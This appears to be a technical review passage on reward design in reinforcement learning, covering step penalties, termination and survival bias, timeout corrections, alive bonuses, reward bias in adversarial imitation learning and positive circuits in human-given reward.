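De Asis, Elsayed and He (2026) note in *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems* that subtracting the average reward can likewise change the best policy in episodic tasks. The technique was designed for tasks that never end.

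### Penalising only the exploratory moves

A step penalty encourages an agent to explore because standing still also loses points. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) found that penalizing only wrong moves can discourage exploration.

In one of their tasks, an agent has to cross a grid along an invisible path. Whenever it steps off the path, it goes back to the start, so it has to remember which moves worked. They trained five kinds of neural network with memory using PPO, with ten runs of each. The agent received +1 for success, and they varied what else it received.

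| Extra reward | Success rate across the five networks |
|---|---|
| None | 0.14–0.20 |
| −1/128 for each step off the path | 0.00 |
| +0.1/128 for re-entering a known square | 0.02–0.07 |
| +0.1 for progress along the path | 0.26–0.75 |

Twenty wrong moves lose only 0.16 points in total, compared with the 1 point earned for success, and Malegaonkar and colleagues state that the penalty leaves the best policy unchanged. But until an agent first reaches the goal, exploring only loses points while staying put loses none, and every network learned to stay put. Adding either of two bonuses for visiting new places raised the success rate to between 0.13 and 0.59.

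The bonus for re-entering known squares also passes the test for a safe per-step bonus, because with γ = 0.995, collecting it forever is worth about 0.16, well below the reward for success. Success still fell sharply. The researchers had set this bonus to occur as often as the progress reward, so the difference between the last two rows supports the earlier point that how informative a reward is matters more than how often it occurs.

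Adding the same progress reward raised success from 0.16 to 0.75 for one network but only from 0.14 to 0.31 for another. A result from one learner on one small task is therefore a poor guide to how much a reward will help a different learner on a larger task.

Some kinds of guidance are also unusually easy to provide in small problems. In the experiments with tiered rewards, states could be sorted by their distance from the goal or by the number of flags collected. In a large task, nobody may know which states are close to success, and a mistaken ranking could lead the agent to useless states.

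The experiments that favour step penalties couldn't have detected termination bias, because the 60-state chain, both versions of MountainCar and the mazes for reward shifting had no bad exit that an agent could use to escape the penalty. They are still good tests of how a penalty affects exploration.

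## Experiments in simulated control and on real robots

The joints of a robot arm can take any angle and speed within their range, so researchers can't list the states and calculate the best policy as they can in a maze. They have to train agents under each reward and compare how they behave. The results depend heavily on when episodes end and on how the learning algorithm handles an ending.

### Three rewards for one reaching task

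In Reacher, a standard simulated task, a two-jointed arm must move its fingertip to a target placed at random on a flat surface. The hard variant has a smaller target than the easy one. Vasan and colleagues trained agents on three versions of each variant.

| Version | Reward on each step | End of the episode |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding reward | +1 inside the target, otherwise minus the distance to it | After 1,000 steps |
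| Contact reward | +1 inside the target, otherwise 0 | After 1,000 steps |
| Step penalty | −1 | When the fingertip is in the target and nearly still |

Agents trained on each version 30 times, always with the same settings, using soft actor-critic (SAC). This method trains one neural network to choose actions and others to estimate Q-values. The agents learned fastest with the guiding reward and fairly fast with the contact reward. With the step penalty, they learned more slowly and the runs varied more.

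The finished policies ranked differently. Over 500 test episodes of 5,000 steps each, the step-penalty policies reached the target about three times faster on the easy task and about twice as fast on the hard one. They also stayed inside the target more than 500 steps longer.

Vasan and colleagues then scored the policies on each other's rewards. On the guiding reward, the policies trained with a step penalty matched those trained on the guiding reward in the easy task and beat them in the hard one. The policies trained on the other two rewards did badly on the step-penalty version because they had trouble slowing almost to a stop in the target.

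The result on the hard task means that the guiding-reward agents hadn't found the best policy for their own reward. The guiding reward may therefore have described the task well, even though SAC didn't fully optimise it. The contact reward is even closer to the step penalty, because subtracting 1 from it at every step gives −1 outside the target and 0 inside. For an arm that arrives and stays, this is the same as a step penalty that stops on arrival. Both rewards make it best to arrive quickly, so the difference in the final policies probably comes from learning or from the other differences between the versions.

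One of those differences, the speed requirement, could explain much of the step-penalty agents' advantage in staying on the target, because only they had to brake to succeed. Giving all three versions the same ending would be a fairer test, but changing the ending rule alone wouldn't be enough. If an agent earned +1 for each step inside the target and its episode ended when it stopped there, it would do better to keep moving inside the target forever.

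The rule for ending episodes may also explain why the agent learned slowly with the step penalty. In the contact version of Reacher, an arm that finds the target can stay there and collect hundreds of rewarded steps to learn from, while in the step-penalty version the episode ends at the first success. Sun and colleagues had found the opposite on simulated arms, which learned much faster with a reward of −1 on each step until success than with +1 on each step after it, but those episodes normally have a fixed length under both rewards.

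### Four real robots

Vasan and colleagues also trained four robots from scratch on camera images, with a reward of −1 on every step until success. Each robot succeeded when its target filled enough of the image, from 1.5% for the UR5 arm to about 25% for Vector, a small wheeled robot.

| Robot | Target | Time limit | Chance successes per 20,000 steps | Training steps | Time in operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
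| Franka arm | Bean bag on a table | 3, 6 or 30 seconds | 12.6, 13.0 or 7.8 | 60,000 | 40 minutes |
| Create, a wheeled robot | Green sticky note | 15 seconds | 18.8 | 100,000 | 1.25 hours |
| UR5 arm | Red blob on a screen | 6 seconds | 14.4 | 100,000 | 1.1 hours |
| Vector | Its charger | 30 seconds | 11.0 | 160,000 | 4.4 hours |

The reported times exclude resets and battery charging. Vasan and colleagues list 1.11 hours for the Franka arm, but 60,000 steps at 25 steps per second take 40 minutes. They say the robots learned within two to three hours, which is too optimistic for Vector.

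All four robots learned their tasks, with five runs each. On the two arms, the team also compared the finished step-penalty policies with policies trained on a guiding reward, which gave 0 to 4 points per step depending on how much of the target was in the camera's view and how central it was. The step-penalty policies were only slightly faster, though they kept the target in view longer. The gap was therefore much smaller on the real arms than in the simulated Reacher task.

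The column of chance successes shows how often an untrained robot, moving at random, reached its target. Before training, the team looked for at least 10 such successes in 20,000 steps. At that rate, one stored step in 2,000 is a success. SAC learns from random batches of 256 stored steps, so about one batch in eight contains a success.

The test is quick, since 20,000 steps take 13 to 33 minutes on these robots. It also suggests how far the theory for tables of Q-values applies beyond tables. In a table, a step penalty makes the agent try new actions until it finds the goal, no matter how unlikely it is to succeed by chance. Vasan and colleagues chose tasks in which random movement already succeeded occasionally, rather than relying on this effect. Because all four tasks passed the test, the robot experiments can't show whether 10 is the right threshold or what happens below it.

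### When a timeout looks like an ending

An agent that hasn't reached its target when the time limit expires is reset. The learner then either counts the value of the next state, as after an ordinary step, or treats that value as zero, as at a terminal state. Many learning programs treat a timeout like a terminal state, and under a step penalty this makes running out of time look like a way to stop losing points.

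Suppose an agent with no discounting gets stuck in a dead end that is 30 moves from the charger. The dead end is worth −30. If the time limit cuts off one in every four steps that the agent spends waiting there, and the learner treats each cut as an ending, the estimate v for waiting settles where

v = −1 + ¾v

which gives v = −4. The dead end now looks better than a cell five moves from the charger, which is worth −5.

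Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, set out the correction:

- At a true ending, the target is r.
- On every other step, including a timeout, the target is r + γ × the estimated value of the next state.

In the dead end, waiting is then worth −31 and leaving is worth −30, so the agent leaves.

The correction is for tasks in which the limit is only a training device. If the task itself lasts a fixed time, the timeout is a true ending, and the agent needs to know how much time is left. Pardo and colleagues illustrated both cases with a small grid that has a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite one. Each move loses 1 point, staying put loses nothing, and training episodes last at most three steps. Q-learning found three different policies:

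- When it treated timeouts as endings and the agent couldn't see the clock, the agent always headed for the nearest goal, even if it had no time to get there.
- When the agent could see the clock, it went to the nearest goal if there was time and otherwise stayed put, which is optimal for a three-step task.
- With the correction, the agent always went for the more rewarding goal, which is optimal when there is no limit.

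Pardo and colleagues also tested the correction on a larger grid with −1 per step and a limit of 200 steps. In an earlier study of this grid, Q-learning had performed much worse when the learner stored and replayed more of its past experience. They reproduced that result over 30 runs. With the correction, learning was much faster and the amount of stored experience had almost no effect. According to them, timeouts happen in different places as the agent improves, so replaying old timeouts as if they were real endings keeps teaching it outdated values. In the dead-end example, an agent that had stopped getting stuck would still replay the steps that made the dead end look good.

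A per-step bonus reverses the error, because the learner treats a timeout as the end of the bonus and so underestimates the value of surviving. In Hopper and Walker2d, two simulated walking tasks that include such a bonus, Pardo and colleagues trained PPO agents with a limit of 300 steps and tested them for up to a million steps. Agents with the correction did much better than standard agents, including those trained with the usual limit of 1,000 steps. One corrected Hopper agent, trained on episodes of only 200 steps, could hop for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time.

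The benefit doesn't seem to be limited to PPO. Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, applied the same correction to TD3, a method related to SAC, and found significant improvements over ten runs. The gains were largest for Ant and HalfCheetah, two simulated bodies whose episodes rarely end in a fall and so reach the time limit more often.

### Choosing the limit and charging for resets

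Even a learner that handles timeouts correctly needs a time limit of the right length. A longer limit gives the agent more time to find the target, but an agent that is stuck somewhere useless wastes that time. Vasan and colleagues counted how often a random policy succeeded in 20,000 steps under different limits, in Reacher and in Ball-in-Cup, where the agent swings a ball on a string into a cup. The count changed substantially with the limit. When they trained agents with 30 runs per limit, the limits that gave more chance successes also led to better learning.

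They conclude that designers should tune the time limit like any other setting of the learner. Changing the limit doesn't change the task, because they define an episode as continuing through resets until the agent succeeds. If a timeout ended the episode, changing the limit would also change the returns.

A short time limit means frequent resets, and each reset takes time because somebody or something has to put the robot back. Vasan and colleagues therefore subtract one point for every time step the reset takes. Counting reset time can change how limits compare. On the Franka arm, limits of 3 and 6 seconds gave nearly the same rate of chance successes, 12.6 and 13.0 per 20,000 steps. But 20,000 steps contain about 267 attempts of 3 seconds and only 133 of 6 seconds, so the shorter limit needs about twice as many resets. If each reset took 20 steps, counting that time would lower the rates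 to about 9.9 and 11.5, and the 3-second limit would narrowly fail the test of 10. The measurements are too noisy to say which limit is better.

These results seem to conflict with the MountainCar experiments by Zhou and colleagues, where resets had little effect under a step penalty. The difference may be that the MountainCar agents found the goal more easily. They had only a few discrete actions to choose from, and the step penalty was apparently enough to get the car out of the valley. An arm that has to choose exact torques for its joints has far more actions to try.

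### Learning when to give up

A fixed limit applies equally to promising and hopeless attempts. In *The Courage to Stop*, Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) let the learner decide when to abandon an attempt during training. Their method, LEAST (short for "learn to stop"), resets the environment when the current Q-value falls below a threshold based on the median Q-value at the same step of recent episodes.

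A low value alone would be a poor reason to stop, because an unfamiliar situation may look bad and still be worth learning about. LEAST therefore also measures how wrong the learner's prediction was on the current step. It calculates a weight

ω = median recent error / current error

and multiplies a positive threshold by ω or divides a negative one by it. For example, if the median Q-value is −20 and the current error is twice the usual size, ω is ½ and the threshold drops to −40. The learner then carries on in a situation that it would have abandoned if it had been familiar.

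Liu and colleagues first tested the idea in mazes with long dead ends, where the reward depended on the distance to the goal. As the mazes got longer, plain SAC got stuck at a score of about 60 out of 100, while SAC with LEAST kept most of its performance. On four simulated walking and running tasks, SAC, TD3 and a third method all learned faster and reached higher final scores with LEAST. LEAST also helped an agent that worked from images, which learned one task about 30% faster. Each result comes from five runs, and the scores often varied more from run to run with LEAST than without it.

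All of these experiments were in simulation, where resets take almost no time. On a robot, giving up would take time, so a learner would need something like the reset charge to avoid doing it too often. Liu and colleagues also don't describe any task with a step penalty. Anyone who combined a step penalty with the option to give up would have to treat an abandoned attempt as a timeout. Pardo and colleagues note that their correction applies to any early stop that isn't part of the environment, and without it the learner would learn that giving up ends the penalty.

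### Bonuses for staying upright

Most of the standard walking benchmarks give the agent a bonus on every step until it falls. The largest is in Humanoid, where a simulated body with two arms and two legs has to move forward as fast as it can. In the current version, described on the Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* page, the agent gets 5 points on every step while its torso is between 1 and 2 metres high, plus 1.25 times its forward speed in metres per second. It loses small amounts for effort and hard impacts. The episode ends if the torso leaves that range or when it reaches the time limit of 1,000 steps (15 seconds).

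Here is what three behaviours would earn, ignoring the small deductions:

| Behaviour | With the bonus | Without the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Stand still for 1,000 steps | 5,000 | 0 |
| Walk at 1 m/s and fall after 50 steps | 312.5 | 62.5 |
| Walk at 1 m/s for 1,000 steps | 6,250 | 1,250 |

Walking without falling earns the most in both columns. These tasks have no goal that the agent could delay reaching, so the bonus doesn't cause the kind of survival bias that stops an agent from finishing. But an agent that is still learning to walk falls, and with the bonus, its attempts earn far less than standing still, as seen in the middle row.

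Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, trained a simple policy by making small random changes to it, running whole episodes, and moving the policy towards the changes that earned more reward. With the standard rewards, which include a bonus for each step survived, this method found policies that made the simulated bodies stand still for a thousand steps. When the researchers subtracted the bonus during training and kept it for the final scores, the method found Humanoid policies that averaged over 11,500 points.

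Mania and colleagues also pointed out that the bonus inflates published scores. Some studies had counted Humanoid as learned at a score of 2,500 or 5,280, although standing still earns about 5,000. With the current weights, the extra 280 points correspond to an average speed of about 0.22 metres per second, or a little over 3 metres over the whole episode. Mania and colleagues used a threshold of 6,000 instead.

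Removing the bonus can also make an agent do worse, however. Reda and colleagues trained TD3 agents on a two-legged walker with a bonus of 0, 1 or 5 per time step, and tested all of them without the bonus. The agents trained with 1, the default, did much better than the others. With 5, the walker balanced and never took a step. With 0, it learned to fall forward, which earns some reward for forward movement before the episode ends.

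The two studies used different simulators, bodies and learners, so they don't directly contradict each other. The choice of learner may matter most. Mania and colleagues suspect that the benchmarks include the bonus to help policies that choose actions partly at random, because those policies keep moving anyway. Their own policies had no randomness, so one that stood still would stay still. Their method also compares the total rewards of whole episodes, and a dive forward earns very little compared with a long walk.

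Standing still can also be the best policy if walking is risky enough. With γ = 0.99, standing is worth 500 points in Humanoid. Walking at 1 metre per second is worth less than that if the agent falls more often than about once every 400 steps, or six seconds. An agent that can't yet walk for six seconds therefore scores more by standing still, and would have to score less for a while to get better at walking.

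The discount factor also affects what agents learn. When Pardo and colleagues trained standard PPO on Hopper without discounting, the agents actively stayed in place and collected the bonus. Training was also highly unstable, because the agents couldn't observe the time remaining and so couldn't tell how many bonuses were still to come.

The details of such bonuses are easy to get wrong. In earlier versions of Humanoid, a bug gave the agent the bonus even on steps when it had already fallen. This added at most 5 points per episode, since a fall normally ends the episode, and the Farama Foundation fixed the bug in the current version.

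### Penalties for effort

Designers often penalize large forces to save energy or protect a motor. This penalty resembles a step penalty, except that an agent can avoid it by doing nothing, without ending the episode.

The best-known example is the continuous version of MountainCar, in which the car can push with any force from −1 to 1. The Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car Continuous* page gives the current definition. Each step subtracts 0.1 times the square of the force from the return, reaching the top of the hill adds 100, and an episode lasts at most 999 steps. A car that never pushes has a return of 0, while one that pushes at full force for the whole episode and fails to reach the top has a return of −99.9.

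Standing still is not the best policy. Even a car that uses full force on every step and arrives at the last moment finishes with 0.1 points, slightly more than a car that never moves. Under the listed equations of motion, a full push to the left followed by a full push to the right gets the car up the hill in fewer than 100 steps, for a return above 90. Discounting reduces the value of slow trips, but with γ = 0.99, a trip at full force still beats standing still if it takes fewer than about 240 steps.

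The agent can't learn any of this until it reaches the hilltop. Random forces between −1 and 1 lose about 0.033 points per step on average, or about 33 in a failed episode, so everything the agent sees before its first success suggests that it shouldn't move. *MountainCarContinuous v0*, an older description of the task, includes a warning that an agent whose first success comes too late will learn to stay still.

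An ordinary step penalty doesn't favor waiting, because waiting loses points too. If the only penalty is on effort, a learner whose estimates start at zero comes to prefer waiting, because its estimate for waiting stays at zero while its estimate for every push falls below zero. The networks that Malegaonkar and colleagues trained learned to stay put for much the same reason.

A designer who cares about both time and energy can penalise both. The Farama Foundation's *MO-Mountaincarcontinuous*, a variant of continuous Mountain Car, gives two separate scores, −1 for each step and minus the square of the force, and the designer can decide how to weigh them. The time penalty makes the agent lose points for waiting, but an episode of random pushing that fails to reach the goal would still lose more.

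Another option is to add the effort penalty later. For new robot models, the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* page recommends starting with the weight on effort at zero and increasing it as needed. An agent that can already reach its goal has received the reward for doing so, so a small penalty can reduce its effort without teaching it to stop.

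## Experiments where the reward is learned from demonstrations or given by people

In most of the experiments so far, a designer wrote the reward and knew whether an ordinary step gained or lost points. When a program learns the reward from demonstrations, or a person gives it by pressing keys, perhaps nobody chose whether an ordinary step's reward would be positive or negative. Its sign can still make the agent prolong the episode or cut it short.

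### A classifier as the source of reward

Adversarial imitation learning trains an agent to copy an expert. The designer supplies recordings of the expert's actions instead of writing a reward. A classifier, usually called the discriminator, learns to tell the expert's actions from the agent's. For any action in any state, it outputs D, the estimated probability that the expert produced that action. The agent earns more reward when D is higher, so it learns to act in ways the classifier can't distinguish from the expert's. The classifier and the agent train in alternation. The best-known version is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL).

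D lies between 0 and 1, and a formula has to turn it into a reward. Three are common:

| Formula | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |

All three rise with D, so they rank single actions identically. But −log(1 − D) is positive however badly the agent imitates, so it adds a bonus at every step, while log D is always negative and adds a penalty. These methods are meant to work without a written reward, but *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that their users therefore need to know in advance whether the task calls for surviving or for finishing quickly.

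### Looping in three states

In their example, the expert goes from the start to a middle state and then to the goal. Suppose the agent instead returns to the start once, visiting start, middle, start, middle and goal.

For each move, a fully trained classifier outputs a number D. This is the move's share of the expert's moves, divided by the sum of that share and the move's share of the agent's moves.

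| Move | Expert's share | Agent's share | D | −log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start to middle | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| Middle to goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1.10 |
| Middle to start | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

With γ = 0.99, the expert's route has a return of 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78. The route with one loop has a return of 0.69 + 0 + 0.98 × 0.69 + 0.97 × 1.10 = 2.44, so the agent gets more reward by looping once than by copying the expert. If the classifier didn't change, looping forever would have a return of about 35. Kostrikov and colleagues give the two positive rewards as 0.3 and 0.477 because they use base-10 logarithms. Changing the base only rescales the rewards, so it doesn't change which route is better.

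At this discount factor, the direct route would give the highest return only if the reward for entering the middle were less than about 2% of the reward for entering the goal. Here it is 63%. With these rewards, the single loop increases the return unless γ is below about 0.73.

More training of the classifier may not help. Once the agent loops forever, only the expert enters the goal, so D for that move approaches 1 and its reward grows. But the agent would leave the loop only if that reward exceeded about 34.5, which requires D to be within about 10⁻¹⁵ of 1. Programs usually cap the reward well below that. Perfect imitation isn't stable either. If the agent copied the expert exactly, both of the expert's moves would have D = 1/2 and earn 0.69. From the middle state, finishing would then be worth 0.69, and looping once before finishing would be worth 1.37.

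Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, derived a version that doesn't depend on the length of the route. They assume a perfect classifier that gives R for the expert's action and 0 for any other. On the last step, finishing earns R. Alternating forever between a wrong action and a right one earns

γR + γ³R + γ⁵R + … = γR/(1 − γ²)

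Looping is at least as good when γ ≥ 1 − γ², which means γ is about 0.618 or more. Nearly every discount factor used in practice is higher.

### A reward for the state after the end

Kostrikov and colleagues traced the problem to the zero that learning programs assign to the terminal state. They fixed it by having the classifier learn a reward for that state too. Whenever an episode really ends, the program adds a step in which the agent sits in an extra "finished" state, marked by a flag, and it does the same for the expert's recordings. The classifier then scores this state like any other. If it gives a reward of r there, ending the episode is worth an additional γr/(1 − γ). The researchers found it more stable to let the learner estimate this value step by step than to insert the formula.

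In the three-state example, suppose the agent and the expert finish equally often, so D = 1/2 in the finished state and the agent gets a reward of 0.69 per step there. Entering the goal from the middle is then worth about 70, compared with about 35 for looping. In a walking task where the expert never falls, only the agent's recordings contain the finished state, so D is close to 0 there. The agent then has a reason to stay upright even under log D, because falling no longer stops the penalties.

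To show how much the formula alone can do, Kostrikov and colleagues trained an agent on Hopper, which has a bonus for staying upright. Their classifier never learned and always output 0.5, so the reward, −log(1 − D), was a constant 0.69 per step. With no information from any expert, the agent scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score. It also beat behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions by supervised learning. An agent that stood still for 1,000 steps would score about the same from Hopper's own bonus of 1 per step. A good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the agent learned anything from the demonstrations.

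They tested the opposite case on a simulated robot arm that had to reach one of three blocks as fast as possible, or push one block next to another. People wearing virtual-reality headsets provided 600 demonstrations. The agent failed completely with −log(1 − D) and no repair, but learned quickly with the repaired algorithm. The published listing of the repaired algorithm uses log D − log(1 − D), so the comparison may have changed the formula as well as the treatment of endings.

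The reward log D − log(1 − D) can be positive or negative, but it can still be biased early in training. At that stage, the classifier easily distinguishes the agent's actions from the expert's, so D is low and most rewards are negative. Kostrikov and colleagues report that such agents commonly end the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

### When a wrong ending is available

The arm's tasks could end only in success. Jena and colleagues used five small grid tasks to study what happens when the agent can also end an episode by failing. *Empty* and *DoorKey* end only when the agent reaches the goal. *GoToDoor* ends when the agent opens any of four doors, but only the red one counts as success. In *RedBlueDoors* the agent must open the red door and then the blue one, and opening the blue door ends the episode even if the red door is still closed. *DistShift* ends when the agent reaches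 the goal or enters lava.

Each agent learned with PPO from 1,000 demonstrations of about ten steps each. The table shows success rates over three training runs, with 20 test episodes per run.

| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| log D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| log D, classifier fixed at 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
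| Learned reward for the finished state | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

With −log(1 − D), episodes always ran to the time limit, which is survival bias in its plainest form.

Fixing the classifier at 0.5 turns log D into an ordinary step penalty of 0.69. With this penalty alone, the agent solves *Empty*, where only reaching the goal stops the penalty. It never succeeds in *RedBlueDoors*, because opening the red door first only delays the end of the episode. In *GoToDoor* it heads for the nearest door, which Jena and colleagues say is red a quarter of the time. They report a success rate of 0.25 in their discussion but 0.38 in their results table, and don't explain the difference.

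Training the classifier removes most of this termination bias. The reward log D still trails log D − log(1 − D) by 4 to 12 percentage points on the three tasks with a wrong ending, but with only three training runs, gaps that size are weak evidence of the bias. The row with the untrained classifier is stronger evidence.

The learned reward for the finished state did worse than log D on all three of these tasks. One likely reason is that the program blanks out everything in the finished state except the flag. The red door and the wrong doors therefore lead to the same state and the same later rewards, so they differ only in the reward on the last step. Jena and colleagues suspect that the large value of the shared later rewards hides this difference. Their own version of the algorithm, built on PPO, also learned more slowly than the others, so some of the gap may come from slow learning.

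They recommend log D − log(1 − D) and support it with the same kind of calculation as before. If a perfect classifier gives R for the expert's action and −R for any other, alternating between wrong and right actions on the last step earns

−R + γR − γ²R + … = −R/(1 + γ)

This is always less than the R for finishing. But the argument holds only if the classifier is already right, and Kostrikov and colleagues' objection was about the start of training. Jena and colleagues also tested only goal-reaching tasks, where ending too soon does less damage than in a task like Hopper.

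### One algorithm with two opposite biases

Testing an imitation method only on walking tasks won't reveal survival bias, because the bias raises the score there. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes a pair of tests designed to expose it. In both, the agent can go back and forth between two states until a limit of ten steps, or leave early for a terminal state. Every reward is +1 in *EarlyTerm+*, so the agent should stay as long as possible, and −1 in *EarlyTerm−*, so it should leave at once. A method with a built-in bias toward staying or leaving passes one test and fails the other.

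They ran three publicly available implementations of GAIL, each with 15 random seeds and demonstrations from an optimal expert. Two of them matched the expert in *EarlyTerm+* and did worse than random behaviour in *EarlyTerm−*. The third did the reverse. Two research groups could both report results for "GAIL" while using rewards of opposite sign.

The tests also exposed a flaw in a method that learns rewards from comparisons between short stretches of behaviour. The implementation compared stretches of equal length and ignored whether one of them ended the episode, so the comparisons left out the episode's length, which was the information the method needed. Since every step in a test has the same reward, every comparison was a tie and the method learned nothing. The agent kept the random reward it started with, and performed like an expert in some runs and like a random agent in others.

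### Trainers who mostly give positive reward

People can also give the reward directly, by watching an agent and pressing one key to approve and another to disapprove. In *Framing reinforcement learning from human reward* (2015), Knox and Stone studied how this feedback interacts with the discount factor and the end of an episode.

Knox and Stone started from earlier evidence that people training agents tend to give more positive than negative reward. In a study by Thomaz and Breazeal, 16 of 18 trainers did so in the first quarter of training, when the agent was performing worst. Knox and Stone then checked 46 trainers from two of their own experiments, in which people taught agents to play *Tetris* or to drive the car in MountainCar. Forty-five had given more positive reward than negative, and the other had given equal amounts. The 45 included eight trainers whose *Tetris* agents couldn't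 clear ten lines in a game.

An agent that adds up these rewards may find a loop that gains points overall, which Knox and Stone call a positive circuit. The bicycle riding in circles is an example with a written reward. At γ = 0.99, a loop that averages 0.5 points per step is worth about 50 points, and a trainer may never give that much for reaching the goal.

To test how much the discount factor γ matters, researchers fitted a reward model to the feedback of each of 19 MountainCar trainers, then trained new agents on the models. With γ = 1, all 19 models produced the worst possible result, a car that never reached the hilltop within the 400-step limit. With γ = 0.99, 18 did. The failing agents collected more predicted human reward than the successful ones, so the failures came from the objective, not from poor learning. However, the original trainers had worked with an agent that considered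 only the next reward, and they might have trained one that looked ahead differently.

To allow for that, a second experiment had people recruited online train a simulated robot to find water in a grid of 30 cells, where the shortest route took 19 moves. They watched the same agent that was learning from them, which used a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. The agent knew the layout and recalculated its plan many times per step, so slow learning couldn't explain a failure. Training stopped after five successes or 300 steps.

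With rewards from 42 trainers, agents succeeded less often as γ rose. More agents succeeded all five times at γ = 0 than at γ = 1, and a difference this large would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.0006). The rewards from 35 of the 42 trainers contained at least one positive circuit. Even among trainers who gave mostly negative rewards, half had created one.

Some trainers adapted. At γ = 0.99 and above, most gave more negative reward than positive, and the trainers whose agents reached the goal were more negative than the others. One person who trained an agent with γ = 0.9 wrote that only the punishment key seemed to work. Punishment alone solves this task because it acts as a step penalty and the episode can end only at the goal. Knox and Stone rejected it as a general method because it assumes that every ending is good and leaves the trainer no way to mark one as bad.

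### Taking away the end of the episode

They also tried making the task continuing. When the robot reaches the water, it reappears at the start, and the agent counts the rewards that follow as part of the same run. Reaching the goal then no longer stops the agent from receiving more praise.

For example, suppose a trainer gives 1 point for each of the 19 moves on the shortest route, and some loop averages 0.5 points per step. With γ = 0.99, the route is worth about 17 if the episode ends at the water, and the loop is worth 50. If the robot instead goes back to the start and the trainer's rewards stay the same, repeating the route is worth 100 and the loop is still worth 50.

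With 107 new trainers, a high discount factor was no longer harmful. Success rates were similar for every γ below 1 and highest at 0.99. Positive trainers no longer did worse, and in the groups with γ up to 0.9 they did better.

Agents that looked further ahead also learned more. An agent that considers only the next reward learns which moves its trainer liked, while one that looks ahead can learn where the trainer wanted it to go. For agents that had succeeded five times, Knox and Stone placed an obstacle on the learned route. At γ = 0.99, 9 of 19 agents found another way to the water, compared with 1 of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at lower values.

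This success depended on an agent that could plan over the whole grid. In larger tasks, learners mostly update their estimates for states near the one they are in. When Knox and Stone gave the agent a planner that worked this way in the continuing task, it took 272 steps on average to reach the water for the first time, compared with 93 for the full planner. They think positive reward was again responsible. Every estimate started at zero, which is pessimistic when rewards are positive, so a few rewards were enough to keep the agent among familiar cells. Higher starting values might help, but Knox and Stone worried that the agent would then ignore its trainer for long periods, frustrating and confusing the person.

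The last experiment, with 59 trainers and γ = 0.99, added a pit closer to the start than the water, so in the episodic version a trainer who only punished would probably drive the robot into the pit. The full planner again did much better when the task was continuing, but when it was episodic, the local planner did better than the full one. Knox and Stone suspect that the local planner was too weak to find the positive circuits, which would have maximised its objective but kept it from the goal.

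They advised treating such tasks as continuing or using a low discount factor, and preferred the low discount factor for applications at the time. They also mentioned a third option that they didn't test, a positive reward for the state after the goal. Kostrikov and colleagues' fix is similar, but the classifier sets the size of the reward.

### Feedback as a message

*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) compared two explanations for why people keep rewarding an agent in a way that leads it round in circles. One is that teachers expect the learner to collect as much reward as possible, as in reinforcement learning. The other is that they use reward as a comment, meaning "that was the right thing to do", and expect the learner to take it that way.

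When a learner makes a single choice, it can be hard to tell whether a teacher is commenting on its action or giving it a reward to maximise. The two differ when the learner can return to where it began. A teacher who comments on each action will reward every correct step, and those rewards can add up to a positive total around a loop. If the teacher expects the learner to maximise reward, they should avoid creating such a loop.

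The researchers asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to walk along a path to a house and stay out of the garden. Each person saw 24 moves, each by a different dog, and rated them on a scale from −1 (a mild shock) to +1 (a few treats). The layout allowed a six-step loop that followed the path and returned through the garden. The average person's ratings for the loop added up to +1.20, and the total was positive for 36 of the 39 people.

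People did think that a dog would take later praise into account. When asked, 92% said that a dog would accept two scoldings followed by four praises over getting nothing, which is almost exactly the choice a dog faced in the loop.

The people giving ratings fell into two large groups of 17 each. One group rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. The other rewarded any step on the path, including steps away from the house, which lets a reward-maximising dog gain reward by pacing back and forth. Only one person gave ratings suited to a learner that maximises reward.

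People might teach more carefully if they trained a single dog that improved over time, so in a second experiment 37 people each trained one dog for eight simulated days. They were told that their bonus depended on how the dog performed afterwards. The dog followed a script in which it appeared to learn the route gradually, then walked the loop on the last day. By then people had begun to reduce their rewards for correct steps, but the loop still earned +0.67 on average, and 24 of the 37 gave it a positive total.

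Because of the script, nobody in these two experiments saw a dog exploit the rewards. A later set did allow for it. Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, published in 2019, included experiments in which people taught real learning algorithms. Some of the algorithms maximised the feedback. Another treated it as evidence about what the teacher wanted, using Bayes' rule:

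probability of a target policy ∝ prior probability × probability of all the feedback so far if that policy were the target

Under this rule, praise for a step along the path makes policies that include the step more probable. Repeating the step brings no benefit, so a positive circuit does no harm. In three sets of experiments, Ho and colleagues found that people were strongly biased towards using feedback as communication. Ho and colleagues also note that a teacher could remove a circuit by rewarding only the arrival at the house, or by punishing backward moves enough to cancel the rewards for forward ones, as potential-based shaping does.

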